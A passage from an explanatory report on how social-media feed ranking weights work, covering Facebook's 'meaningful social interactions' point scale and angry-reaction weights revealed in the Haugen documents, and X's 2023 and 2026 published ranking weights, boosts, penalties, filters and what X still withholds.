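One remedy is to assign groups of connected people to the same version of the feed, an approach Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2017) analyse in *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks*. Suppose people on the new feed have 70% of their friends on it, while people on the old feed have 30% of their friends on the new one. The model above then gives a difference of a + 0.4b, or 0.9%. This is closer to the true 1.5% but still too low, because some friendships cross group boundaries. The test is also less precise, because the platform is assigning thousands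 of groups instead of millions of individuals.

LinkedIn has directly measured how a change to a member's connections affects that member. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) built small clusters, each consisting of one member and that member's immediate connections. They applied a change to the connections in some clusters but not in others, then compared the central members of the two groups. The method captures only effects that travel one step through the network. It needed few enough resources for LinkedIn to run dozens of these experiments a year.

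### Effects that take months

A test can also mislead if it ends too soon. People may try something because it is new and then lose interest, or they may need weeks to learn that a feed has become more useful. The benefits of the quality signals at Facebook and YouTube described earlier took months or longer to appear.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method Google developed to test whether seeing poor advertisements makes people less willing to click on later ones. Google showed two groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference that remained had to come from habits formed earlier. The quality of past advertisements did change people's willingness to click, and Google used the findings to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by half.

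The same design could work for a feed, but it would capture only what readers learn, and people who write posts adapt too. If 1% of readers get a feed with a higher reply weight, an author has almost nothing to gain from posts designed to attract replies. After a full launch, the new weight applies to the whole audience, so the incentive is much larger. Running the 1% test for longer would not show how authors respond to that larger incentive.

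### X's boost for mutual follows

The fullest public example of a weight change comes from X in July 2026, when Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, meaning accounts that follow each other. The ranking system had lacked data on who people's mutuals were. As a result, Bier wrote, friends were appearing less in people's replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Bier also expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

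X did not need to retrain its prediction model to make the repair. The repository documents the whole change, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the calculation. A predicted reply normally has a ranking weight of 5. If the reader and the author follow each other and the post is original rather than a reply or repost, the system adds 15, for a total of 20.

The bonus affects only the reply term. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a reader will reply to a friend's post, that term rises from 0.10 to 0.40. At a 0.1% chance, it rises from 0.005 to 0.02, which may not move the post at all. The change favours friends the reader seems likely to answer and does little for friends whose posts the reader only likes.

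Press accounts differed on what X had changed. Hutchinson wrote that people would see more posts from profiles they follow. Moon (2026), in *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*, described a boost for replies in friends' comment sections. In the published code, the bonus applies to original posts in the main feed. Both effects are possible, because friends who see a post more often have more chances to reply.

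The change reportedly raised the number of original posts by 1.8% and reduced time on the platform by 0.13%. For someone who spends half an hour a day on X, that is a drop of just over two seconds. A rule that time spent must never fall would have blocked the change, but X kept it, apparently judging that the extra posts were worth the lost time.

If X assigned readers to groups at random in the usual way, interference could have hidden much of the effect on posting. In a test on 1% of users, an author with 200 mutuals would have, on average, only two with the new feed, and so would get few extra replies whichever group the author was in. After a full launch, all 200 would have it. If replies from mutuals encourage authors to post, the test would have measured very little of that effect.

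User reactions varied in ways that the averages did not show. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) collects posts from people who were delighted to see their friends again, but also from several whose feeds now seemed to contain nobody else. One user wanted a mix of 90% mutuals and 10% other accounts. Among those whose feeds had filled with mutuals, one person followed more than 2,000 accounts and another more than 4,000. thezvi followed about 300 and saw nothing so extreme. People with thousands of connections probably have many more eligible posts for the bonus to lift, so the same 15 points can fill one person's feed and barely change another's.

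thezvi also counted the accounts in the feed. Accounts that thezvi followed supplied 27% of the first 300 items in April and 37% after the July change. This fits the intended effect, but it is one person's feed, and three months of other changes to X's code and to thezvi's own habits lie between the two counts.

After complaints about repetitive feeds, X reportedly reviewed 30 timelines with and without the change and released a follow-up fix. An A/B test on millions of users can measure a 0.13% drop in average time spent on the app, but that average doesn't show whether someone's first screen contains only posts from the same few friends. Reviewers can spot this by reading timelines, though a small sample can easily miss rare faults. A random sample of 30 timelines has a 96% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 10% of users, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects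 1%.

The boost remained after the complaints. The bonus was still 15 in the August code, and in December Mick still put a reply between mutuals at 20 points.

### Removing the highest-paid accounts

In June 2026, a month before the mutual-follow boost, X tested removing its 30 highest-paid accounts from the feeds of 3% of users. Time spent on X and the number of daily users both reportedly rose.

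If X has about 550 million users, an experiment on 3% of them includes 16.5 million people. Under the same assumption about variation as before, comparing them with an equally large group on the ordinary feed is enough to detect a change of about 0.1% in time spent.

The result suggests that the ranking system was showing these accounts' posts where other posts would have done better, even by X's own measures of activity. That can happen when posts are scored on the reactions they are likely to get, because a post may attract many replies and still leave the reader less inclined to keep scrolling or return the next day. The experiment can't show which ranking weight was responsible, because it removed accounts without changing the formula.

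The test also doesn't show what would happen if X removed the 30 accounts from every feed. During the test, the accounts could still reach the other 97% of users, so they had good reason to keep posting as before. If they lost their whole audience in the main feed, some might leave X or change what they post, and other accounts might copy their methods to take their place. To learn how authors respond to losing reach or pay, X would have to vary each author's reach or pay and track what they post.

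## What happened when Facebook changed what counted?

Facebook provides the fullest record of how authors respond to new ranking weights. In 2017 and 2018 it raised the value of emoji reactions, comments and reshares for all users, and by April 2019 publishers and political parties had told its staff that the new ranking rewarded harsher posts. The public knows this because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The collection holds more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues), Gizmodo's directory of those it has published.

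### Five likes for a reaction

In February 2016 Facebook gave people five alternatives to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Krug (2016), in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, explained that the company would at first treat each one, just as it treated a like, as a sign of what the person wanted to see.

The next year Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on the Haugen documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) link the decision to a decline in how much people were posting and talking to each other. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger feeling. Facebook also tended to give very high weights to new features it wanted people to use.

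Outsiders learned the direction of the change but not its size. Digital Trends reported that reactions now counted for more than likes and that all types of reaction counted equally. Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", though each one counted five times as much as a like.

When all reactions had equal weight, an angry reaction raised a post as much as a loving one. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although Facebook would then show them similar posts more often.

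### Points for meaningful interactions

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. The company's teams never worked out why, though they suspected that video and other professionally made material was partly responsible. That November, Facebook chose a new goal for the feed, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and its staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count.

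*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, describes how Facebook staff developed the scale. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after getting extra feedback. The scale therefore drew on both what people valued and what was expected to make them post more. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the survey apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments.

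The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal article that first reported the scale, gives slightly different values for invitations, with 5 points for a reply and 30 for a significant one. The two accounts agree on the rest.

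A comment generally counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Tone didn't matter, so a five-word insult could earn the same 30 points as a five-word congratulation. Facebook then multiplied the total by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points.

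Facebook used these points to measure interactions that had already happened. To increase the total, its ranking system favoured posts that its models predicted would earn more points. Suppose one friend posts a holiday photo and another reshares an article about a political row. Using invented probabilities, the reader has a 20% chance of liking the photo and a 0.5% chance of writing a significant comment on it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. For the article, the chances are 5% and 2%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks first. If a significant comment were worth 5 points instead of 30, the photo would rank first, with 0.225 to the article's 0.15.

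When Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he presented it as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more from that time. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. Internally, staff also gave a business reason. They feared that people who stopped interacting might eventually leave.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. Results varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that the new ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September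 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Facebook first tested three strengths of the scale on a subset of users, but authors had little reason to adapt until the full launch.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were now doing best. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos did poorly, as did articles about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

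BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher checked part of the complaint in November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The pattern also appeared when the researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was a correlation, and a provocative article might attract both angry comments and clicks under any ranking system. Still, it showed that publishers could benefit from angering readers.

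Political parties described the same pressure. In an April 2019 note, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for a shift in its posts, which it estimated had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report from Poland carried by Stars and Stripes.

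These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for a campaign it would have run anyway. Outside measurements are also inconclusive. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which may explain the rise. A comparison with Twitter gives somewhat better evidence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports a study of posts by local US party groups from 2016 to 2021, which found that by autumn 2018 engagement with Republican pages had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

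### The downstream term

Facebook's data scientists paid particular attention to reshares because they found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019, one of the data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshares shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

Staff later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. Most of a post's score depended on what the reader might do with it. The downstream term added credit for what other people might do if the post travelled along a chain of reshares. In a simplified version, the system could multiply the chance that the reader reshares a post by the points it expects that reshare to bring in:

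downstream term = p(reshare) × expected points from people further along the chain

Suppose the reader has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and the model predicts that the reshare would produce 100 points. The term then adds 1 point. If the reader's own likely reactions are worth 0.4 points, the score rises from 0.4 to 1.4, mostly because of how strangers might react. A post that starts an argument each time someone reshares it would gain more than a family photo shared only among friends.

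In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other topics. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a goal and was now also using it as a guardrail metric, which could block a repair to the formula.

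Limiting the change to particular topics was difficult in practice because software first had to recognise each post's topic. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a month-long test, staff explain that their civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence, and those posts would keep their downstream boost. They planned to remove this boost for all content and test two alternatives: slowing posts spreading quickly through reshares, and lowering the rank of reshares of reshares. The test would cover 4% of users in most of the countries Facebook classed as most at risk, excluding the United States, with a quarter of those users as the control group.

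### From five points to zero

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality news, civic and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. They also found political figures "weaponizing" the reaction. Some staff defended the angry reaction, pointing out that anger can be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

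The angry reaction was rare overall. According to a 2020 document, people used it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, before any adjustment for relationships, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from loves and 63 billion from likes. Removing the points from angry reactions would barely change the total, but could greatly affect the posts where those reactions were concentrated.

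Facebook reduced the weight in steps:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | Love and sad 2 |

The date of the last step is approximate. Merrill and Oremus place it in September, while Metz cites a September 15 internal post about changes planned for around October 1.

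Facebook could have given the reactions different weights a year earlier. In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to make some reactions worth one like or nothing. Another proposal, made by the end of the year, would have kept love and sad at four likes. An employee called the idea an easy fix because it avoided the harder job of identifying toxic comments. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A colleague later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by choosing not to distinguish between emotions. But equal weights had uneven effects. One employee noted that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet the formula still counted it in the post's favour.

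In the meantime, Facebook tried lowering the rank of posts that attracted a disproportionate share of angry reactions. The documents do not make clear where Facebook used this method or how well it worked. Such demotions could fail because scores had no upper limit, as another finding from 2019 shows. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and a post with that score would stay at the top even after its score was halved to 500 million.

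In 2020 further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook also considered public perception when setting the final weight for these reactions. In a July document, staff said they had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of these reductions or how precisely Facebook measured activity. Facebook also planned other changes for the same time, including no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. The change to the angry weight may therefore not explain all of the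 improvement.

A weight of zero also did not lower a post's score, as a negative weight would have. Anger could still raise the score in other ways, such as when a furious reader wrote a long comment.

### Meta's replies and the limits of the leaks

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, denied that its ranking had divided society. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will find ways to exploit "any optimization" and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook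 had already taken likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company continually refined the formula.

Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* quotes a former member of Facebook's integrity staff who said that many of the documents were posts and comment threads on an internal network where anyone could give an opinion on anything. The copies that news organisations obtained leave out employees' names and job titles, so readers often can't tell whether a comment came from a decision-maker or a bystander. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, adds that people leak material that contradicts a company's public statements, while dissenting views inside the company may never come out. The point scale and the notes on launches are therefore stronger evidence than employees' remarks about Facebook's effect on politics.

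Press coverage can mislead too. The Post's headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that this could make readers think Facebook had singled out anger, when love and the other reactions had the same weight. But Techdirt mistakenly says that only the angry reaction fell to four points in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that all five reactions did.

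### Later court cases and leaks

Investors used the Haugen disclosures to sue Meta over its public statements. In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim over Zuckerberg's description of the MSI change as a success, because the investors had not alleged facts showing that it was false or that he disbelieved it. But the court ruled that a statement calling it "simply false" to claim that Facebook amplifies ideas people disagree with was not mere opinion, because evidence could prove or disprove it. The court had to accept the investors' allegations as true at that stage, so it made no finding about what the ranking system did. In December 2025 the investors asked to proceed as a class. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025) describes a motion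 focused on young users' safety and on exemptions from content rules for powerful accounts.

The feed has since moved far from the purpose of MSI. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends. Friends' original posts make up less than 15% of what people see in the main feed. The court, which ruled that Meta held no monopoly, attributed the shift to several causes, including the spread of smartphones and faster mobile data. News also became less visible between 2021 and 2024. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), a study of nearly a decade of users' reactions to news, attributes this decline to changes in the ranking system.

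In March 2026 the BBC reported on dozens of research documents from Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. One study described how posts that outrage people get disproportionate engagement, which the ranking system treats as a sign that people want more of them. Another passage, which compares such posts to fast food, matches the November 2018 memo that CNN had quoted, so that part confirms the earlier leak rather than adding to it. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for money. The article contains no newer point values.

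## What did X reveal when it published its weights?

Facebook's point values were leaked, but Twitter published its own. It released a first set of ranking weights in March 2023. In August 2026 the company, by then called X, released a new set along with much of the code that uses them. It updated the code in three releases between those dates, but didn't include current weights.

### From Twitter's code to a Grok-based model

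In March 2023 Twitter put code for the For You feed on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the release as highly redacted and incomplete, though nothing in it suggested the published parts were not genuine.

Anyone who looked for the ranking weights in the main code would have found zeros. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an outside reader's guide, the code defined each weight as an adjustable setting with a default of 0.0. The working values were in a second repository, which held machine-learning code. Five of the ten were:

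| Predicted action | Ranking weight, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 |
| Report | −369 |

These weights strongly favoured conversation. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying, and a 1% chance of writing a reply that the post's author responds to. The chance of a like adds 0.05 to the post's score, the chance of a reply adds 0.27, and the chance of an answered reply adds 0.75.

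Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", also had a large weight. Narayanan welcomed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the system what they didn't want.

X updated this code in September 2025. *Reference & Glossary*, a companion to the reader's guide, compares the two releases and defines more than a dozen components. These include a "light" ranker for the initial selection, a "heavy" ranker for the final scores, and SimClusters, which groups accounts into communities with shared interests.

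X then replaced most of this system. On January 10, 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days, including the code that recommends advertisements. He also promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. X published the code on January 20 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Its main component was a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots. X had adapted this transformer from Grok-1, an open model from Musk's AI company xAI.

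Although X announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, it still scored posts with a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* quotes the function that calculated this sum. The function multiplied the predicted probability of each of 18 actions by a constant with a name such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT or REPLY_WEIGHT, and added the results. The new system had more ranking weights than the 2023 system, which had ten, but X published only the new weights' names.

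The multipliers that lower the scores of some posts were also missing, so codepointer had to explain them with example values of 0.7 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow and 0.3 as the lowest multiplier for an author who appears repeatedly. The values X published in August were 0.75 and 0.25.

Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* were unimpressed by the January 2026 release. The computer scientist John Thickstun said that more of the decision-making was moving into neural networks that even X's engineers could not fully understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, said that the score now depended on how likely Grok thought a person was to like or share a post, rather than on actual numbers of likes and shares. That overstates the difference, since Twitter's 2023 score also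 used predicted reactions. The larger loss for outsiders was that they could no longer read the list of inputs or the weights, both of which they could read in 2023.

The next major release came on May 15, after 16 weeks rather than four. It included a small demonstration model that programmers could run from start to finish, but this was not the model X used. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a walk through the code, contrasts its single transformer with the many separate services in the 2023 release. X left out the parameters module, which contained the numerical weights, and the published scoring code would not compile without it. Programmers could read the scoring formula but could not calculate anyone's score.

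In July, Musk promised to open-source X's entire codebase. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

### The weights in the August release

On August 13, 2026, X published working weights. The release made the public codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was releasing. He also said X's engineers would consider code changes proposed by outsiders.

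*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main things X released besides the weights: its filtering code, its systems for scoring spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs its prediction model, Phoenix. X also supplied artificial data and smaller configurations so that programmers could try the system without access to X's servers. The licence lets anyone copy and modify the code.

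Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) gives the fullest list of the August weights:

| Predicted action | Ranking weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Other sharing through the app | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
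| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Expanding a photo or opening a video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The negative weights are large partly because people rarely take the actions they penalize. On August 14 X added a comment to the code explaining that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012. With a weight of −0.5, the chance of a report would subtract only 0.000025 and would almost never affect the order of posts.

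The weight on viewing time is small, but it applies to every predicted second. A predicted 30 seconds adds 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. A long post that people read to the end could therefore gain more from viewing time than from likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the contribution also depends on how the system scales its predictions. A separate prediction of whether the reader will linger on the post at all has a weight of zero.

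Likes and reposts have the same weights as in 2023, but the weight for a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, and the list has no separate entry for a reply that the author responds to. In the earlier example, the 2% chance of a reply now adds 0.10 and the like still adds 0.05, so conversation now counts for much less. The mutual-follow boost restores some of its value, but only between people who follow each other.

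Readers of the code disagree about how many predictions enter the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty, each with its own weight, while Foreground Digital lists twenty. The higher count may include predictions with a weight of zero, which X can calculate without affecting the feed.

### Adjustments after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that X makes after adding up the weighted predictions.

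The first step deals with posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones. X compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts keep their order relative to one another but rank below every post with a positive total. The compression also prevents errors at the next steps. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75, which X meant as a penalty, would bring the score closer to zero and move the post up.

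X can then pick one qualifying post from a little-known author and raise its score to about the level of the posts in positions 15 and 16. In the August code, the author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views. Antipov adds that the post could be no more than 24 hours old. Without this step, a new author might never appear in enough feeds for the system to learn who likes their posts. Most small accounts will still see little benefit on any given request, because many posts may compete for one place.

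The third adjustment lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The published figures fit this formula, where *n* is the number of posts by the same author that X has already counted in that reader's batch:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The share approaches 25% but never falls below it.

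Spacing posts out by a few hours would not necessarily help an author avoid this penalty. Foreground Digital says that spacing works because the penalty applies only when two of the author's posts land in the same batch. But each batch belongs to a reader's request and can include posts from different times of day. Someone who opens X once in the evening may have an author's morning and afternoon posts in the same batch.

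X next multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. It does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only their original posts avoid the reduction. The third post by an unfollowed author would keep about 33% of its score after both adjustments (0.4375 × 0.75). The code also contains a much smaller factor of 0.00001 for new users, which would fill their feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow, but X had it switched off by default.

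The last step makes the feed more varied. X uses a determinantal point process, a method that chooses a set of items by weighing their quality against their similarity. In the textbook version, the value of choosing two posts together is:

value = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quality of each post, and s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated posts to 1 for identical ones. Two posts with a quality of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 have a combined value of 0.19. Replacing one of them with an unrelated post of quality 0.5 raises the value to 0.25, so the method selects the weaker but different post. X applies its own version to roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would rank posts by score alone.

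Antipov describes this step as moving similar posts apart. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it determines only which posts are kept, and X then sorts those posts by their original scores. If so, two similar posts that are both kept could still appear next to each other.

### Rules that a score can't overcome

The August release also revealed much of the system that decides whether a post may appear. The system can allow the post, cover it with a warning or remove it. The rules are stricter when the reader doesn't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 extra checks in that case.

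Some of those checks use "high recall" classifiers, which catch as much spam as possible but also flag more legitimate posts. X tolerates those errors when recommending posts by strangers, but hiding a post from someone who chose to follow its author would be a more serious mistake. A post can therefore reach followers normally and disappear from everyone else's recommendations. Antipov suggests this is why some authors keep getting reactions from their regular audience while views from new people suddenly stop.

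These rules rely on labels for spam, malicious links, sexual and violent images, hate speech, impersonation and compromised accounts, among other things. One label, FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the main feed. Another, for violations of X's civic integrity rules, can confine a post to its author's own page. The code also included a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted in a comment above it.

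These rules limit what anyone can learn from the weights alone. A post with a disqualifying label won't be shown to strangers, however high its predicted engagement and however much weight likes or replies are given.

### Changes from August to December

X has continued to update the code and weights since August. The "not interested" weight has changed four times:

| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in size |
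|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% |

The first two increases were exactly 10%. This looks more like staff raising an existing setting in round steps than a program searching for the best value, though the numbers alone aren't enough to be sure.

The weight on likes also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" grew more slowly, by 29%, so it went from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times in December. The weight on sharing by direct message stayed at 5, so the penalty went from about 9 times that weight to 11.

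The two changes could therefore move posts in opposite directions. For example, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a post with a 2% chance of a direct-message share would both have scored 0.014 in August if each also had a 0.2% chance of "not interested". With the December weights, the first would score 0.030 and the second −0.011, which would send the second post to the bottom of the feed.

The weights on copying a link, following the author, blocking, muting and reporting were the same in December as in August. The weight on a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274. The December formula gives a weight of 0.385 to clicking into a post and staying at least ten seconds, an action that does not appear in Foreground Digital's August list. Together, these two weights favour posts that keep readers after the click over posts that only attract the click.

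X also changed its boost for little-known posts. It raised the follower limit from 1,000 to 50,000, but the boost now covers only the first two hours or 200 views of a new original post. Since early December, X has shown these posts only to people who read the language they are in. A post consisting of a single image or a few emoji may not get the boost, because X might not be able to identify its language.

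Other additions were in the code but switched off in early December. One would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attracted more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity". Another would show only one copy of an image that several accounts had posted. The formula already included a prediction of whether someone will finish a video, with a weight of zero.

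Some changes to the feed may never appear in the weights. In October Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better predictions could move long posts up or down even if the weight per second stayed at 0.004.

### What X still keeps private

The largest omission from the August release is the trained prediction model. X published Phoenix's design but not the learned parameters it uses in the live system, according to *What's missing*, part of a reader's guide to the release. X also withheld the indexes that Phoenix searches for posts, the server that runs the live search, the store of who follows whom, and the process that builds each person's history of actions.

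Without these, outsiders can calculate a score only if they already have the predictions. For example, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply give a score of 0.075 under the August weights. But outsiders can't find out what chances X would predict for a particular reader and post. As Coleman told TechCrunch, people can run the ranker outside the company, but a model trained on artificial data will not reproduce a real person's feed.

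X also kept much of its labelling private. It uses a system called Grox to check posts with its Grok models, and it published the names of the checks but not the prompts that tell the models what to look for. Some rule files are missing, and in several places X replaced the severity score at which a rule takes effect with a placeholder, 9.99. A post's author can learn that a label for spam or abuse exists and how it affects the post's reach, but often not exactly what triggers it.

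These gaps combine in the labels that X added in November for posts that fish for reactions. According to X's description, a post labeled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. But X has not published the prompt that identifies reply bait or the final switch that determines whether the penalty applies. Some settings for the boost to little-known posts also vary between experimental groups, Antipov notes, so even a published value may not apply to everyone.

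The August release also left out the auction that chooses advertisements, though it showed how X places them among posts. Musk had promised in January to publish all the code that determines which advertisements people see.

### The "Under the Hood" report

Along with the August release, X began testing a tool that tells people about labels on their own accounts and posts. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that X wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. Limiting a person's reach without telling them is popularly called "shadowbanning."

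X has a settings page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing which labels X applied to their account or posts over that period. At first X offered the file only to a random group of eligible accounts that were at least a year old.

The file contains totals, according to TechCrunch. An author might learn that some posts had a spam label last month but not which ones, which makes the cause hard to work out. The file also covers labels, not scores, so it will show nothing unusual if a post does badly because the model predicts few replies or because the author has already appeared in many readers' feeds that day.

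In September X began disclosing restrictions it had imposed to comply with local laws. People can now see whether X withheld any of their posts after a legal demand, and in which country (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*).

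## Why is a weight change hard to describe?

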